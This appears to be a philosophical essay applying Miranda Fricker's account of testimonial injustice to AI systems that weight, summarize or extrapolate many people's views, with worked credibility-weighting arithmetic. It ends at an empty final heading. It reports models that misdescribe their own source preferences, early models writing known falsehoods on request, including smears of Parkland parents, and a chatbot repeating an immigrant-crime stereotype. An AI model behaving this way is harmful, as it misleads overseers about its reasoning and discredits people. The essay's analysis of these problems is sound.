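# Testimonial injustice in AI systems that combine human views

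## Testimonial injustice, and how AI systems combine human views

A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice about who they are leads a hearer to give them too little credibility. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named and analyzed it as a feature of ordinary conversation. It is now relevant to AI because software weighs, summarizes and predicts the views of large numbers of people, which usually involves an explicit or implicit estimate of whom to believe.

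In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of a book on the ethics of knowing, Fricker (2007) develops the concept from two works of fiction. One is Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, set in the 1950s. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and Marge Sherwood, who was about to marry him, suspects his supposed friend Tom Ripley of murder. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts, she suspects Ripley because he has Dickie's rings, which Dickie had told her he would never take off. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Marge is right about Ripley. On Fricker's reading, Greenleaf thinks he is helping a distressed young woman toward a more objective view, and he may have no idea that her sex affects how he hears her.

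The other case is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Robinson, a young Black man, faces a charge of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in boyhood. Then the prosecutor asks why Robinson used to do her chores for nothing, and Robinson answers truthfully that he felt sorry for her. The all-white jury sees a Black man's pity for a white person as presumption, and the answer destroys whatever trust they had in him. The jury convicts. Fricker insists that the jurors really believe Robinson is guilty, rather than convicting a man they privately think innocent. Prejudice has shaped what they take to be true, which is why Finch ends his summing-up by telling them to do their duty and then, under his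 breath, to believe Robinson.

### What the definition includes and leaves out

Marge and Robinson both receive a credibility deficit, meaning less credibility than the evidence that they are offering the truth supports. Trust in a speaker has at least two parts, competence and sincerity, and the cases divide along that line. Greenleaf does not suppose that Marge is lying; he doubts that she can tell a fact from a feeling. The jurors think Robinson is a liar. Behind each deficit stands an identity prejudice, a prejudice for or against people as members of a social group. Fricker's definition of the central case joins the two elements: the speaker gets a credibility deficit, and the hearer's identity prejudice is what causes it. Each condition is necessary, and together they suffice. (Whether software can meet the condition about the hearer is a matter of dispute.)

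A credibility deficit presupposes a correct amount of credibility. Fricker holds that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. This norm does not require equal credibility for everyone, so someone who trusts a hydrologist over a passer-by about groundwater complies with it. Fricker does not expect precision, since she doubts that any exact science could determine how much a speaker should be believed.

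Fricker also thinks that credibility differs from goods such as wealth or health care, which are hard to distribute fairly because they may be scarce. In conversation, believing one person usually doesn't require believing another less, but in many AI systems it does. In a weighted average, the weights add up to one, so giving some speakers more weight means giving the rest less. The same is true of Robinson's trial, which Fricker herself describes as a zero-sum contest between his word and the white girl's.

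Credibility excess means giving someone more credibility than the evidence supports. Fricker grants that it can do harm. A family doctor is burdened when patients credit him with specialist knowledge, and a professor who wants criticism of a draft gets little help from a colleague who admires her too much. But Fricker does not count single cases of excess as testimonial injustice, because overrating people does not insult them as knowers. Her one exception is cumulative. If everyone flatters a member of a ruling elite from childhood until he becomes dogmatic and deaf to criticism, he may have been wronged as a knower over the long run. This account leaves open how to judge excess in a system of relative weights, where giving one person too much weight necessarily gives someone else too little.

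Some credibility deficits involve no injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she has met, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a physician. He is actually an ethicist employed in a medical department. When he criticizes a position in her specialty, she gives his opinion less credibility than she would give a fellow ethicist's. Her mistake gives him a credibility deficit, but Fricker classes it as innocent error. She says the same of a version in which the web search was hopelessly careless, where the ethicist is at fault as an inquirer but has not demeaned anyone. The moral badness of testimonial injustice has to come from something morally bad in the hearer's judgment, namely prejudice. Fricker admits that excluding innocent error is largely a matter of terminology and that others may prefer to call it a weak form of the injustice. Anyone examining an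 AI system for testimonial injustice therefore has to know why it gave somebody's report a low weight, because the low weight alone does not establish the charge.

Fricker defines a stereotype neutrally, as a widely held association between a social group and an attribute. Using one is not in itself a fault. Some stereotypes are reliable, and Fricker thinks hearers could hardly manage without them because they have to judge strangers quickly. A prejudicial stereotype is a disparaging association that resists contrary evidence because of a morally bad feeling about the group. It can affect people's judgments even when they don't agree with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Fricker's example of a feminist who sincerely believes in equality but still finds herself taking female political candidates less seriously.

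Prejudices differ in how many areas of a person's life they affect. Suppose the referees of a science journal hold a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method. Researchers who use it get less credibility than they deserve, and their careers may suffer badly, but the prejudice does not affect how they are treated in court or in politics. Fricker calls such an injustice incidental. Even an identity prejudice can be local in this way, as at a conference she heard about where most of the scientists dismissed philosophers of science as out of touch. A tracker prejudice, by contrast, follows a person through many areas of life, such as work, politics and law, as racial prejudice does with Robinson. The testimonial injustice it produces is systematic, because the same prejudice exposes the person to other injustices too. Fricker treats systematic cases as central because they bear on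 social justice at large, but she adds that an incidental injustice, repeated often enough, can still ruin a life. Tracker prejudices deserve particular attention in software that many institutions share, since one person may then meet the same system as a job applicant, a patient and a citizen.

### Missed knowledge and the wrong to the speaker

Testimonial injustice does two kinds of damage. One is epistemic, because the hearer misses knowledge. Greenleaf, for example, wants to know what happened to his son but turns away the person who could tell him. Fricker observes that prejudice seldom makes people reject an obviously credible statement outright. More often it lowers the speaker's credibility somewhat, and sometimes this is enough to put the statement below the threshold for belief. If a hearer acts only on claims she considers at least 70 percent likely, a prejudice that lowers her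 estimate from 75 to 65 percent changes her opinion only slightly but stops her from acting on the claim. This harms everyone who relies on her conclusion.

The hearer morally wrongs the speaker as a knower. The ability to give knowledge to others is closely tied to the ability to reason, and in Fricker's view an attack on it is an injustice in itself, whatever the consequences. Those consequences can be severe. Robinson loses his liberty and then his life, when prison guards shoot him during what they describe as an escape. In less dramatic cases, people lose promotions or confidence in their own minds. Prejudice may even produce behaviour that seems to confirm it. Marge becomes more distressed when Greenleaf treats her as hysterical, which makes his judgment of her look correct.

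These harms can occur separately, so a test of an AI system's accuracy can miss one of them. If a system discounts a woman's report but learns the same fact from a man, its answer is accurate and there is no epistemic harm, but the system has still given the woman less credibility than her evidence earned.

### Three operations on many people's views

An aggregation system is an AI system that weights, summarizes or extrapolates the views of many people to produce one result. Products often combine these operations, but the three handle speakers in different ways.

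Weighting determines how much each report counts when reports conflict, and some systems do it by explicit formula. In the Community Notes program on the social network X, volunteers rate short corrective notes attached to posts. *Contributor scores*, a 2024 page of the program's documentation, describes a second round of scoring that counts only raters with at least ten ratings and a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. The score rewards people for recognizing which notes readers of different viewpoints will find helpful. Because it is based on past performance, it is closer to Fricker's norm than a guess based on someone's name would be, though people may find a note helpful even if it is false.

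In other systems nobody writes the weights down. Many chatbots answer questions by retrieving documents and composing a reply from them, but the documents may disagree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined how 13 openly downloadable language models handle such conflicts. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer when the tables had no source, then named a source for each table and measured how far the probabilities moved. Because the entities and sources were invented, the models could not rely on remembered facts or the reputation of a real newspaper.

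Answers consistently shifted most toward government agencies, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse the order. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect, and most models slightly favored women and older people. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that language models heavily discount women's word on matters of this sort. However, it covers a narrow range of statements, and stereotypes about intuition or honesty have much less bearing on a dry fact in a table than they would on Marge's suspicion or Robinson's defense. Preferring a civil registry as the source for a date of birth is also sensible, and is not testimonial injustice. Schuster and colleagues do establish that these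 models apply credibility weights that no developer had to set. The models' own accounts of those weights are not fully reliable. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model asked directly which of two sources was more credible reversed the preference it had shown in practice.

Summarizing turns many contributions into a text short enough for someone to read. Public comments on regulations are the clearest real example. When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency has to respond adequately to the significant comments, which can number in the thousands. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told a panel that agencies have used AI to analyze comments for some time. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that it may use AI to pick out "substantive"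 comments, separate the arguments in them, sort those by theme and write summaries of individual comments. Human staff supervise the process and draft the agency's responses. The EPA also warns the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often informs the agency better than a thousand form letters. Summarizing comments for this purpose therefore requires judging which ones are informative, not just counting how many people hold each view.

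Extrapolation goes beyond what people have said to predict what they would think under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or after longer discussion. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, create such conditions for real people. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organizers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Average opinion often changes substantially. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce this process with language models. The researchers built simulated participants from the records of people who took part in South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori poll, ran them through the same survey and deliberation, and compared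 each stage with the real results. The simulated participants did not match the real participants' opinions even at the start, and they discounted arguments attributed to their peers.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. Volition here means what a person would choose with better understanding. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to get box B. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky included the last condition because people shape one another. He argues that predicting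 what each person would decide alone in a padded cell would be unrealistic and would leave out the social influences that make people kinder. A strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might prevail over a mild and confused one held by 60 percent, so agreement is not the same as a majority. He hoped to capture moral growth, so that an AI would not lock in practices that later generations will condemn as people now condemn slavery.

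Nobody has built such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, calls it far too difficult for a first advanced AI and reserves it for a later one whose builders are very confident of their methods. The system would extrapolate the volition of every living person and give each equal weight. The proposal is still under discussion. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations rather than human flaws, raises an objection that bears directly on prejudice: the final test of correctness is still what people would want, with no outside standard to overrule it.

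### Where each operation judges credibility

In weighting, the judgment about a speaker is the reliability assigned to them, usually written q, which is the probability that their report is true. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of the problem in which a description of the speaker can affect the conclusion only by changing q. If a system has no explicit q, its credibility weights have to be inferred from how much the answer changes when the source changes.

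Summarizing software spreads the judgment over several small decisions, including whether to label a comment substantive or leave it out, whether to give an argument its own heading or fold it into a general one, and how to word it. If a resident writes that her well water turned brown in the week a plant opened, a summary could record a dated observation or say only that some residents expressed concern. The second version turns her evidence into a feeling, as Greenleaf did with Marge's, and this can happen even in a summary that omits nobody. The software may have cues to who is speaking. The federal comment form requires a first and last name from anyone who comments as an individual, though people can also comment anonymously, and a comment's style may suggest a good deal about its writer. Human review is a limited safeguard. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language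 Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that checking a summary of a huge comment record may require staff to go through the record again by hand, which is the work the summary was meant to save. He suggests testing the software on past rulemakings against the agency's own analysis. That would reveal where the software departs from the earlier reading, but not a prejudice it shares with the earlier readers.

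A system that extrapolates people's wishes must judge whose testimony is credible before it counts any wishes. To predict what people would want if they knew more, it needs to decide which facts they would learn, and much of human knowledge rests on testimony. It must then estimate who would persuade whom if people had longer to develop together. Giving each person's final wishes equal weight doesn't correct misjudgments of credibility in either step. For example, a better-informed Herbert Greenleaf would certainly want Ripley arrested, but a system would predict this only if it had already accepted Marge's testimony about the rings.

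## Can a system without beliefs wrong a speaker?

Fricker defines testimonial injustice as a credibility deficit that a speaker suffers because of a hearer's identity prejudice. An aggregation system can produce such a deficit whether or not anything in the software resembles a belief. It does so if it gives less weight to a resident's report about her well than her reliability supports. It is harder to say whether the software is a hearer or can hold a prejudice.

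### Hearers, duties and prejudice

Software takes in statements about the world, and its output can depend on who made them. For reasons like this, Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, calls AI systems "quasi-knowers". They process information for purposes such as inquiry, though in his view they have no intelligence or intentions. A quasi-knower can take the hearer's place in an exchange, but unlike Robinson's jurors, it does not believe that the speaker is lying. Often there is a human hearer too. When officials read a machine-written summary of public comments, the commenters are addressing the officials, and the software is closer to a clerk who passes messages along.

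A hearer does not always owe the speaker a fair assessment. Maitra (2010), in *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, imagines Zara, who has more news than she can read and deletes an article as soon as its writer identifies himself as a supporter of the Tea Party, a right-leaning American political movement. She knows little about the movement, and this writer happens to be trustworthy on his subject. Zara underrates him because of a prejudice, yet Maitra thinks she does him no injustice, since she never owed him a fair assessment. Jurors do owe one, because they took on that obligation when they agreed to serve. Maitra adds that the speaker's stake in the outcome may also matter. By this reasoning, an agency that has to respond to significant comments owes commenters a fair assessment, even when software reads the comments. Writers are owed much less when a program picks one person's morning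 news, although a program that picks the news for millions is no longer like Zara's private habit.

Prejudice is the hardest condition for software to meet. In *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice* (2016), Fricker defines a prejudiced attitude as the product of "motivated maladjustment to the evidence". The motive can be unconscious, such as a desire to feel superior or to fit in with one's group. Training adjusts a language model to predict text and to give answers that score well, and there is no obvious place in that process for such a motive. In a footnote, Fricker considers a person who links a bad trait to a stigmatized group out of habit, without any motive. She grants that this would be a bias and not a prejudice. She thinks such cases are so unusual that the distinction hardly matters, but bias without a motive may be the normal case in software.

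Lackey's *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* gives a less demanding definition, which describes prejudice as a failure to respond properly to evidence and does not mention motive. A model can fail in that way, and a tester can check by giving it a speaker's long record of accurate reports. If the model still discounts the next report because of the speaker's group, and by as much as it did without the record, it has the resistance to evidence that marks a prejudicial stereotype.

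### Where the fault lies

In *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, McWilliams takes Fricker to mean that every testimonial injustice is culpable, both ethically and in how the hearer handles evidence. But the fourth chapter of Fricker's book allows that some hearers are not to blame. Sato (2023) explains in *Testimonial Injustice, Epistemic Bad Luck, and Transformative Responsibility*, an article in Japanese, that Fricker excuses people who live at a time when a prejudice is so deeply embedded in norms and institutions that they could hardly notice it. Fricker's example is Greenleaf, who in the 1950s had little access to the ideas that would have shown him what was wrong with his remark to Marge. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, Fricker proposes responding with what she calls moral-epistemic disappointment to people in the distant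 past whom it makes no sense to blame.

She nevertheless holds that Greenleaf does Marge a grave testimonial injustice. This fits awkwardly with her view that a blameless mistake about a speaker's profession is not an injustice. *Testimonial Injustice and the Puzzle of Hearer Culpability* (2025) raises the related difficulty that stereotypes often bypass conscious thought. It argues that even if hearers are responsible for the earlier habits that let a stereotype in, some hearers who commit the injustice are not culpable.

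Fricker's 2016 paper offers a possible answer by separating a prejudiced judgment from the source of its fault. Fricker imagines two people who assess writing samples for academic jobs. The first unwittingly rates men's work above women's because of her own prejudice, and Fricker thinks she is to blame, just as people blame a selfish person who is unaware of being selfish. The second has no motive for bias and no reason to suspect herself, but she has absorbed a bias from the people around her, who committed the original fault. Fricker considers her blameless but still responsible, and compares her to a lorry driver, in an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who kills a child who steps into the road. The driver did nothing wrong, but he rightly feels a regret that no bystander could feel, and wants to make amends. Likewise, the assessor should withdraw her ratings, have others reassess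 the work without names attached, and try to change the procedure.

A trained model is much like the second assessor. It learned its pattern from text in which people had already misjudged one another. But she can recognize what she has done and try to repair it, while a deployed model changes only when somebody decides to change it. The duties Fricker gives her therefore fall to the developers and the organizations that use their software.

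Developers can't claim innocence on the ground that they had no reason to suspect a problem. Philosophers have discussed testimonial injustice under that name since 2007, and Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed all listed Google affiliations when they applied the idea to AI in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024). A developer might still be blameless for a particular pattern that reasonable testing would have missed. Fricker denies that any formula about knowledge or control can settle such cases, so somebody has to judge how much testing it was reasonable to expect.

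Another of Fricker's examples fits users better. In it, a hearer has good reason to trust a speaker who turns out to have been careless, so the resulting false belief is the speaker's fault. An official who relies on a summary from an apparently sound program is in that hearer's position until there are signs that the program treats some commenters unfairly. The prejudice may well originate in the discourse that the model learned from, but nobody can ask that discourse to reassess a comment. Fricker rejects the idea that responsibility stops with the discourse, since everyone would then leave things as they are. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* she argues that police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice too, because people who can't get a fair hearing can't contest how an institution treats them.

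### Statistical bias, unjust structures and amplified prejudice

A skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that the software does anyone an injustice. On this view the developers may be negligent, but the model has only a statistical bias. The main premise comes from Fricker, who writes, in a passage that Luzzi (2023) quotes in *Testimonial Injustice from Countervailing Prejudices*, that the "ethical poison" of testimonial injustice must come from ethical poison in the hearer's judgment. A model has no ethical character, so its low weights would count as innocent errors, like that of the hearer whom a web search misled about a speaker's profession. Crawford's *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* also supports the skeptic, because it locates the wrong in a response that the hearer cannot justify to the speaker, and software does not owe anyone a justification. The skeptic can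 add that statistical bias may be serious, unlawful and worth fixing, and that calling it statistical bias directs attention to data and measurement instead of imaginary attitudes.

This is a persuasive reason not to accuse the model, but the speaker still has a complaint against the agency that uses it, and often against the developer. The web search went wrong by accident and might have misplaced anybody, whereas if a model gives women's reports less weight because many earlier writers did so without good reason, prejudice explains the error. An agency that uses such a model on people it owes a fair hearing also can't justify the result to them.

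Elizabeth Anderson (2012) goes further and argues that an arrangement can be unjust in itself. In her example, as Fricker retells it in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), a court uses a list of expert witnesses that nobody has updated for years, so it keeps calling the same white men and never hears from the experts a current list would include. Nobody has to misjudge anyone for this to happen. Fricker accepts the extension but thinks that such an injustice must occur before the person speaks. If one of the missing experts spoke in court, a particular person would receive her words with prejudice, and the injustice would be interpersonal as well as structural.

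This division was not drawn with summarizing software in mind. When the software drops a submission, the commenter has spoken but no person has heard her. Anderson's account can describe this and Fricker's original definition can't, which is a strong reason to accept the structural account for AI. But the structural account needs a way to tell an unjust pattern from a merely uneven one. Fricker suggests anchoring structural cases in possible exchanges between people, which yields a rough test. The pattern is unjust if a human reader who treated the commenter the same way, for the reasons that produced the pattern, would have done her an injustice.

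Kay and colleagues describe AI mainly as passing on human injustice. Generative AI, which produces text or images, learns prejudices from its training data and repeats them to a huge audience. They call this amplified testimonial injustice. The software's output can override the person it discredits only if people give the software too much credibility. Mollema gives the fictional example of Immanuel, an immigrant who asks a city's chatbot about housing in the center. The chatbot repeats a stereotype about immigrants and crime, which contradicts the city's policy but has the authority of an official source.

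Kay and colleagues' evidence is less direct than their theory. They cite tests in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked OpenAI's models to write up 100 known falsehoods. GPT-3.5 complied with 80 percent of the requests in January 2023, and GPT-4 with all of them in March. One falsehood was that parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were paid actors. The tests show that those early models would reproduce an attack on witnesses when asked, but not how much weight the models would have given the parents' own statements in a dispute, which is what matters for an aggregation system.

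Kay and colleagues also count deliberate cases, such as people using Microsoft's image generator to make racist propaganda, as manipulative testimonial injustice. Fricker's 2017 paper excludes such cases. She uses the example of The Talented Mr. Ripley, in which Ripley exploits Greenleaf's sexism to discredit Marge but does not misjudge her himself, because he knows she is right. In Fricker's view, Greenleaf commits the testimonial injustice, and what Ripley does should have a different name. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since fake complaints submitted in bulk to discredit a neighborhood call for security measures, while a learned prejudice calls for changes to the model.

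Two more of their categories concern hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's term for the harm people suffer when shared concepts leave their experience hard to understand, as happened to women before there was a term for sexual harassment. A model may misrepresent a group because it lacks the relevant background, or give people worse information because of who they are. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from the same airstrike, on average, when asked in Turkish than when asked in Northern Kurdish. Mollema keeps these categories and adds others. One is testimonial spurning, as when an automated asylum system rejects an applicant who has supplied everything the rules require. Another is generative hermeneutical erasure, the gradual loss of local concepts when people rely on systems that explain the world in Western terms by default. Auditors need different tests for these categories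 because a model may assess every speaker's credibility correctly and still have no adequate way to describe what some of them are talking about.

### Moral views as testimony

The examples so far have mostly been reports of fact, but people who comment on a proposal also describe their feelings, make moral judgments and state what they want. A credibility deficit means something different in each case.

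| Kind of statement | Example | What a credibility deficit would be |
|---|---|---|
| Factual report | "My well water turned brown the week the plant opened." | The system treats the report as less likely to be true than the speaker's reliability supports. |
| Report of one's own experience | "The noise keeps me awake and I dread the nights." | The system assumes, without evidence, that she is exaggerating or misreading her own state. |
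| Moral judgment | "It is unfair to put every plant next to the poorest part of town." | The system gives her judgment or her reasons less weight than it would give those of an equally informed and careful person. |
| Preference | "I want the plant closed, even if the jobs go." | The system doubts that she really wants this, or treats the wish as a confusion to correct. |

Reports of experience are clearly testimony, and they are especially vulnerable to prejudice because other people have few ways of checking them. The speaker usually has the best evidence, so the main reason to doubt her is that she may be insincere. Robinson's most damaging answer, that he felt sorry for Mayella Ewell, was a report of this kind. The jury could have checked his disabled arm, but it had only his word for what he felt.

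Fricker's norm is harder to apply to moral judgments. If some moral claims are true, the norm could apply to them in principle, but there is no agreed list of correct answers from which to calculate a speaker's reliability. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone should accept a moral claim just because someone else makes it. If moral claims are neither true nor false, there can be no evidence that a speaker is offering the truth, so credibility in Fricker's sense doesn't apply.

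Prejudice can still do damage on all of these views, in two ways. First, moral judgments usually depend on facts. The complaint about the poorest part of town assumes that earlier plants went there too, which can be checked, and a system that doubts the speaker's facts will also discount her conclusion. Second, prejudice can determine whether anyone considers her reasons. Luzzi notes that the philosopher Christopher Hookway has argued that people can suffer testimonial injustice when they ask questions or propose hypotheses, so the concept need not be limited to assertions. Luzzi also describes men who accepted that a woman's claim was true but assumed she had no good grounds for it. A summary does something similar if it records that some residents consider the site unfair but omits their argument. An auditor examining moral views should therefore measure whether the system's output includes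 people's reasons, as well as how often each conclusion appears.

Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, argues that prejudice against the content of testimony is common enough to require a new approach to reducing testimonial injustice, because the usual approach concentrates on prejudice against speakers. An identity-swap audit would miss prejudice against content, since it changes only the speaker, not the statement.

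When a system simply counts votes, a bare preference counts whether or not the person is seen as credible. Credibility matters when the system extrapolates from preferences, because it may then override what people say they want, as in Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the two boxes. If the system is quicker to treat poor people's wishes as resting on a mistake, it will replace their stated wishes more often than other people's.

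### Credibility excess and prejudices that cancel out

An auditor who follows Fricker's definition compares the weight each speaker gets with the weight that speaker deserves, and looks for shortfalls caused by prejudice. Several philosophers think this would miss real injustices. José Medina argues that excess credibility usually goes to members of advantaged groups and typically comes with deficits for others. Lackey quotes his complaint that it is short-sighted to look only at individual moments in an exchange. An auditor who accepted Medina's argument would record the weights of whole groups over many exchanges, including how much more weight the favored group gets than its reliability supports.

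Davis (2016) discusses cases in which a hearer calls on people, against their will, to speak for their social group. The hearer gives them too much credibility because he assumes all members of the group think alike. The corresponding error in an aggregation system can be measured by how far one member's statement changes the system's estimate of what the other members think. A summary that presents a single comment as "the view of Muslim residents" would make this error.

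Lackey argues that giving someone too much credibility can also insult them. If people treat a Black man as an authority on drugs simply because he is Black, they wrong him as a knower at that moment, even if it never harms him later. An auditor has to measure each topic separately, because in an average across topics, extra weight on his views about drugs might offset too little weight on his views about literature.

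Lackey's main argument is about how credibility is distributed. She describes a research team in which the men correctly judge the women to be reliable but overrate themselves, so they never accept what a woman says when it conflicts with their own view. The women have the credibility their evidence supports, but it doesn't help them when they disagree with the men. Lackey calls this distributive testimonial injustice, a term that also covers cases in which the hearer overrates third parties.

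Overrating one speaker can lead a system to reject the answer of others it rates correctly. Suppose two women give one answer to a yes-or-no question and a man gives the other. Each person is right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely at the start. The women's answer then has an 80 percent chance of being right. If a system correctly rates the women at 80 percent but rates the man at 95, it will give his answer a probability of about 54 percent and side with him. An audit of the women's ratings alone would miss this error.

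Fricker could reply that the men on Lackey's team already violate her norm, because they give themselves more credibility than the evidence supports. The remaining question is whether the women are victims of that mistake. In a system that weights speakers relative to one another, they plainly are, so Lackey's argument is stronger for AI than for much ordinary conversation. Under her argument, an auditor has to measure everyone's weight, including the weight a chatbot gives its own stored answer when a user contradicts it.

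Experts need the same scrutiny. Lackey discusses American trials in which doctors testified that bleeding under the membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina and brain swelling together proved that someone had shaken a baby. Audrey Edmunds, who was caring for the child in one such case, went on trial in 1996. The jury convicted her on this testimony alone, and she received an eighteen-year sentence. Research from 2001 onward showed that infections and other illnesses could cause the same symptoms. Lackey objects to letting one expert cancel all the other evidence, not to giving experts considerable weight. An auditor could count how many independent reports it takes to outweigh a single expert. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse a model's preference for a more credible source, so the models they tested have such a threshold.

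Lackey's category of normative testimonial injustice concerns evidence that a hearer should have had. In Lackey's example, her daughter leaves the cat out on a winter night. If it was her job to check, she cannot excuse herself by saying she thought he was inside. Similarly, people who read only sources that agree with them may be at fault even if their beliefs fit the evidence they have. A chatbot that retrieves documents before it answers can have the same defect, even if it treats every retrieved document fairly. An auditor has to find what the search left out, add it and see whether the chatbot then gives the speaker more credibility.

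Luzzi makes the most radical proposal, that prejudice can wrong a speaker even when the hearer gives them exactly the right amount of credibility. In his example Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent, tells a colleague, Alex, that a defendant must be withholding information. Alex is prejudiced against Black people and in favor of upper-class people. The two prejudices are equally strong, so Alex believes Kelly exactly as much as the evidence supports. Luzzi argues that Alex still treats Kelly unjustly, because one prejudice does not excuse another. To the objection that Alex has avoided injustice by luck, he replies that a second moral flaw, not luck, offsets the first prejudice.

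It is doubtful that this moral argument applies to software, because it depends more than the others on the quality of the hearer's reasoning. But Luzzi also observes that Alex will misjudge a Black speaker without the accent and an upper-class speaker who is not Black, and this practical point applies fully to a model. An auditor who compared Kelly only with a white working-class lawyer, whom neither prejudice affects, would find no gap. The same could happen if the auditor used a speaker whose race and class were not stated. To separate the effects, the auditor has to test all four combinations of race and class.

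## How prejudiced credibility is learned and what it does to the result

How far a credibility deficit changes a system's answer depends on how the system combines reports. For yes-or-no questions there is a best rule, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. The rule gives each speaker a credibility weight of

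log(q / (1 − q)),

where q is the speaker's reliability and log is the natural logarithm. The system adds up the weights on each side and chooses the answer with the larger total. No other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the speakers err independently, both answers were equally likely at the start and every q is correct.

The formula comes from odds. If a woman is right 80 percent of the time, she is four times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no, so her yes multiplies the odds of yes by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A speaker with a q of 0.5 is no more reliable than a coin toss, so the weight is zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and the system counts the speaker's yes as evidence for no. Greenleaf treats Marge much as if her q were 0.5, while a juror who thinks Robinson lies about everything sets Robinson's below 0.5.

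Suppose five residents say that waste from a plant reached their wells, and an engineer says it did not. A system assigns each resident a reliability of 0.6 and the engineer 0.9. The residents' weights add up to 2.03 and the engineer's weight is 2.20, so the system gives a probability of about 54 percent that the engineer is right. If all six are in fact right 80 percent of the time, the correct totals are 6.93 for the residents and 1.39 for the engineer, and the odds are 256 to 1 that the residents are right.

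The system produces this result only if it both underrates the residents and overrates the engineer. If it underrated only the residents, they would win by 2.03 to 1.39. If it overrated only the engineer, the residents would win by 6.93 to 2.20.

The damage also extends beyond one dispute. Because the engineer outweighs the residents combined, the system always gives the engineer's answer, whatever the residents say. It is therefore right 80 percent of the time. If it gave all six people equal weight and tossed a coin when they split evenly, it would be right 94 percent of the time.

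Berend and Kontorovich also analyze a more cautious rule for cases where each speaker has only a short track record, which sets the weight at the estimated reliability minus one half. Even with the prejudiced ratings, the residents would then win with a total weight of 0.5 against the engineer's 0.4. Because the cautious rule gives less weight to speakers rated as outstanding, it can't make full use of one truly outstanding expert, but it also reduces the influence of someone who is overrated.

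Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all five residents are repeating what one neighbor told them, they should count as little more than one witness. A system is right to discount them if it has evidence of copying, but if it assumes copying because the residents belong to the same group, it makes the mistake Davis describes of treating members of a group as interchangeable.

Even if a chatbot reads the six statements without calculating this sum, we can use the formula to judge how far its answer should move when one more independent witness agrees. The formula therefore also gives us a benchmark for the chatbot's implicit credibility weights. Training can distort those weights in several ways.

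### Text that records disbelief

A language model first learns to predict text, and much of that text describes people making claims and other people responding to them. Kay and colleagues argue that models pick up prejudices about whom to believe from such text. Their opening example is Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to take water from the polluted Flint River. Residents reported discolored tap water that smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic investigators later found alarming levels of lead.

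A model trained on the whole story of Flint can learn that the residents were right. But most disputes between residents and officials never attract investigators, so the written record may end with the officials' dismissal. If writers often describe one group's complaints with words such as "claimed" or "unfounded", a model that predicts those words well has learned how people received the complaints. It has not necessarily learned how often they were true, because prejudice can lead people to dismiss true complaints.

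According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters that developers use to clean training data disproportionately remove African American English, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. This variety makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. A model may therefore learn about these speakers largely from what others write about them.

This account is plausible, but Kay and colleagues argue for it without measuring it. The training text also contains *To Kill a Mockingbird* and much other writing that condemns unjust disbelief, so we can't predict the net effect from theory alone. Schuster and colleagues found that most models slightly favored women as sources of simple facts, so we shouldn't assume the direction of the effect either. Identity-swap audits measure the effects of names and occupations on finished models, but any difference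 they find could have entered at a later stage of training. A direct test would train two models on text that differed only in how often people believed a certain group, then compare how much weight each model gave to members of that group.

### Reliability inferred from agreement

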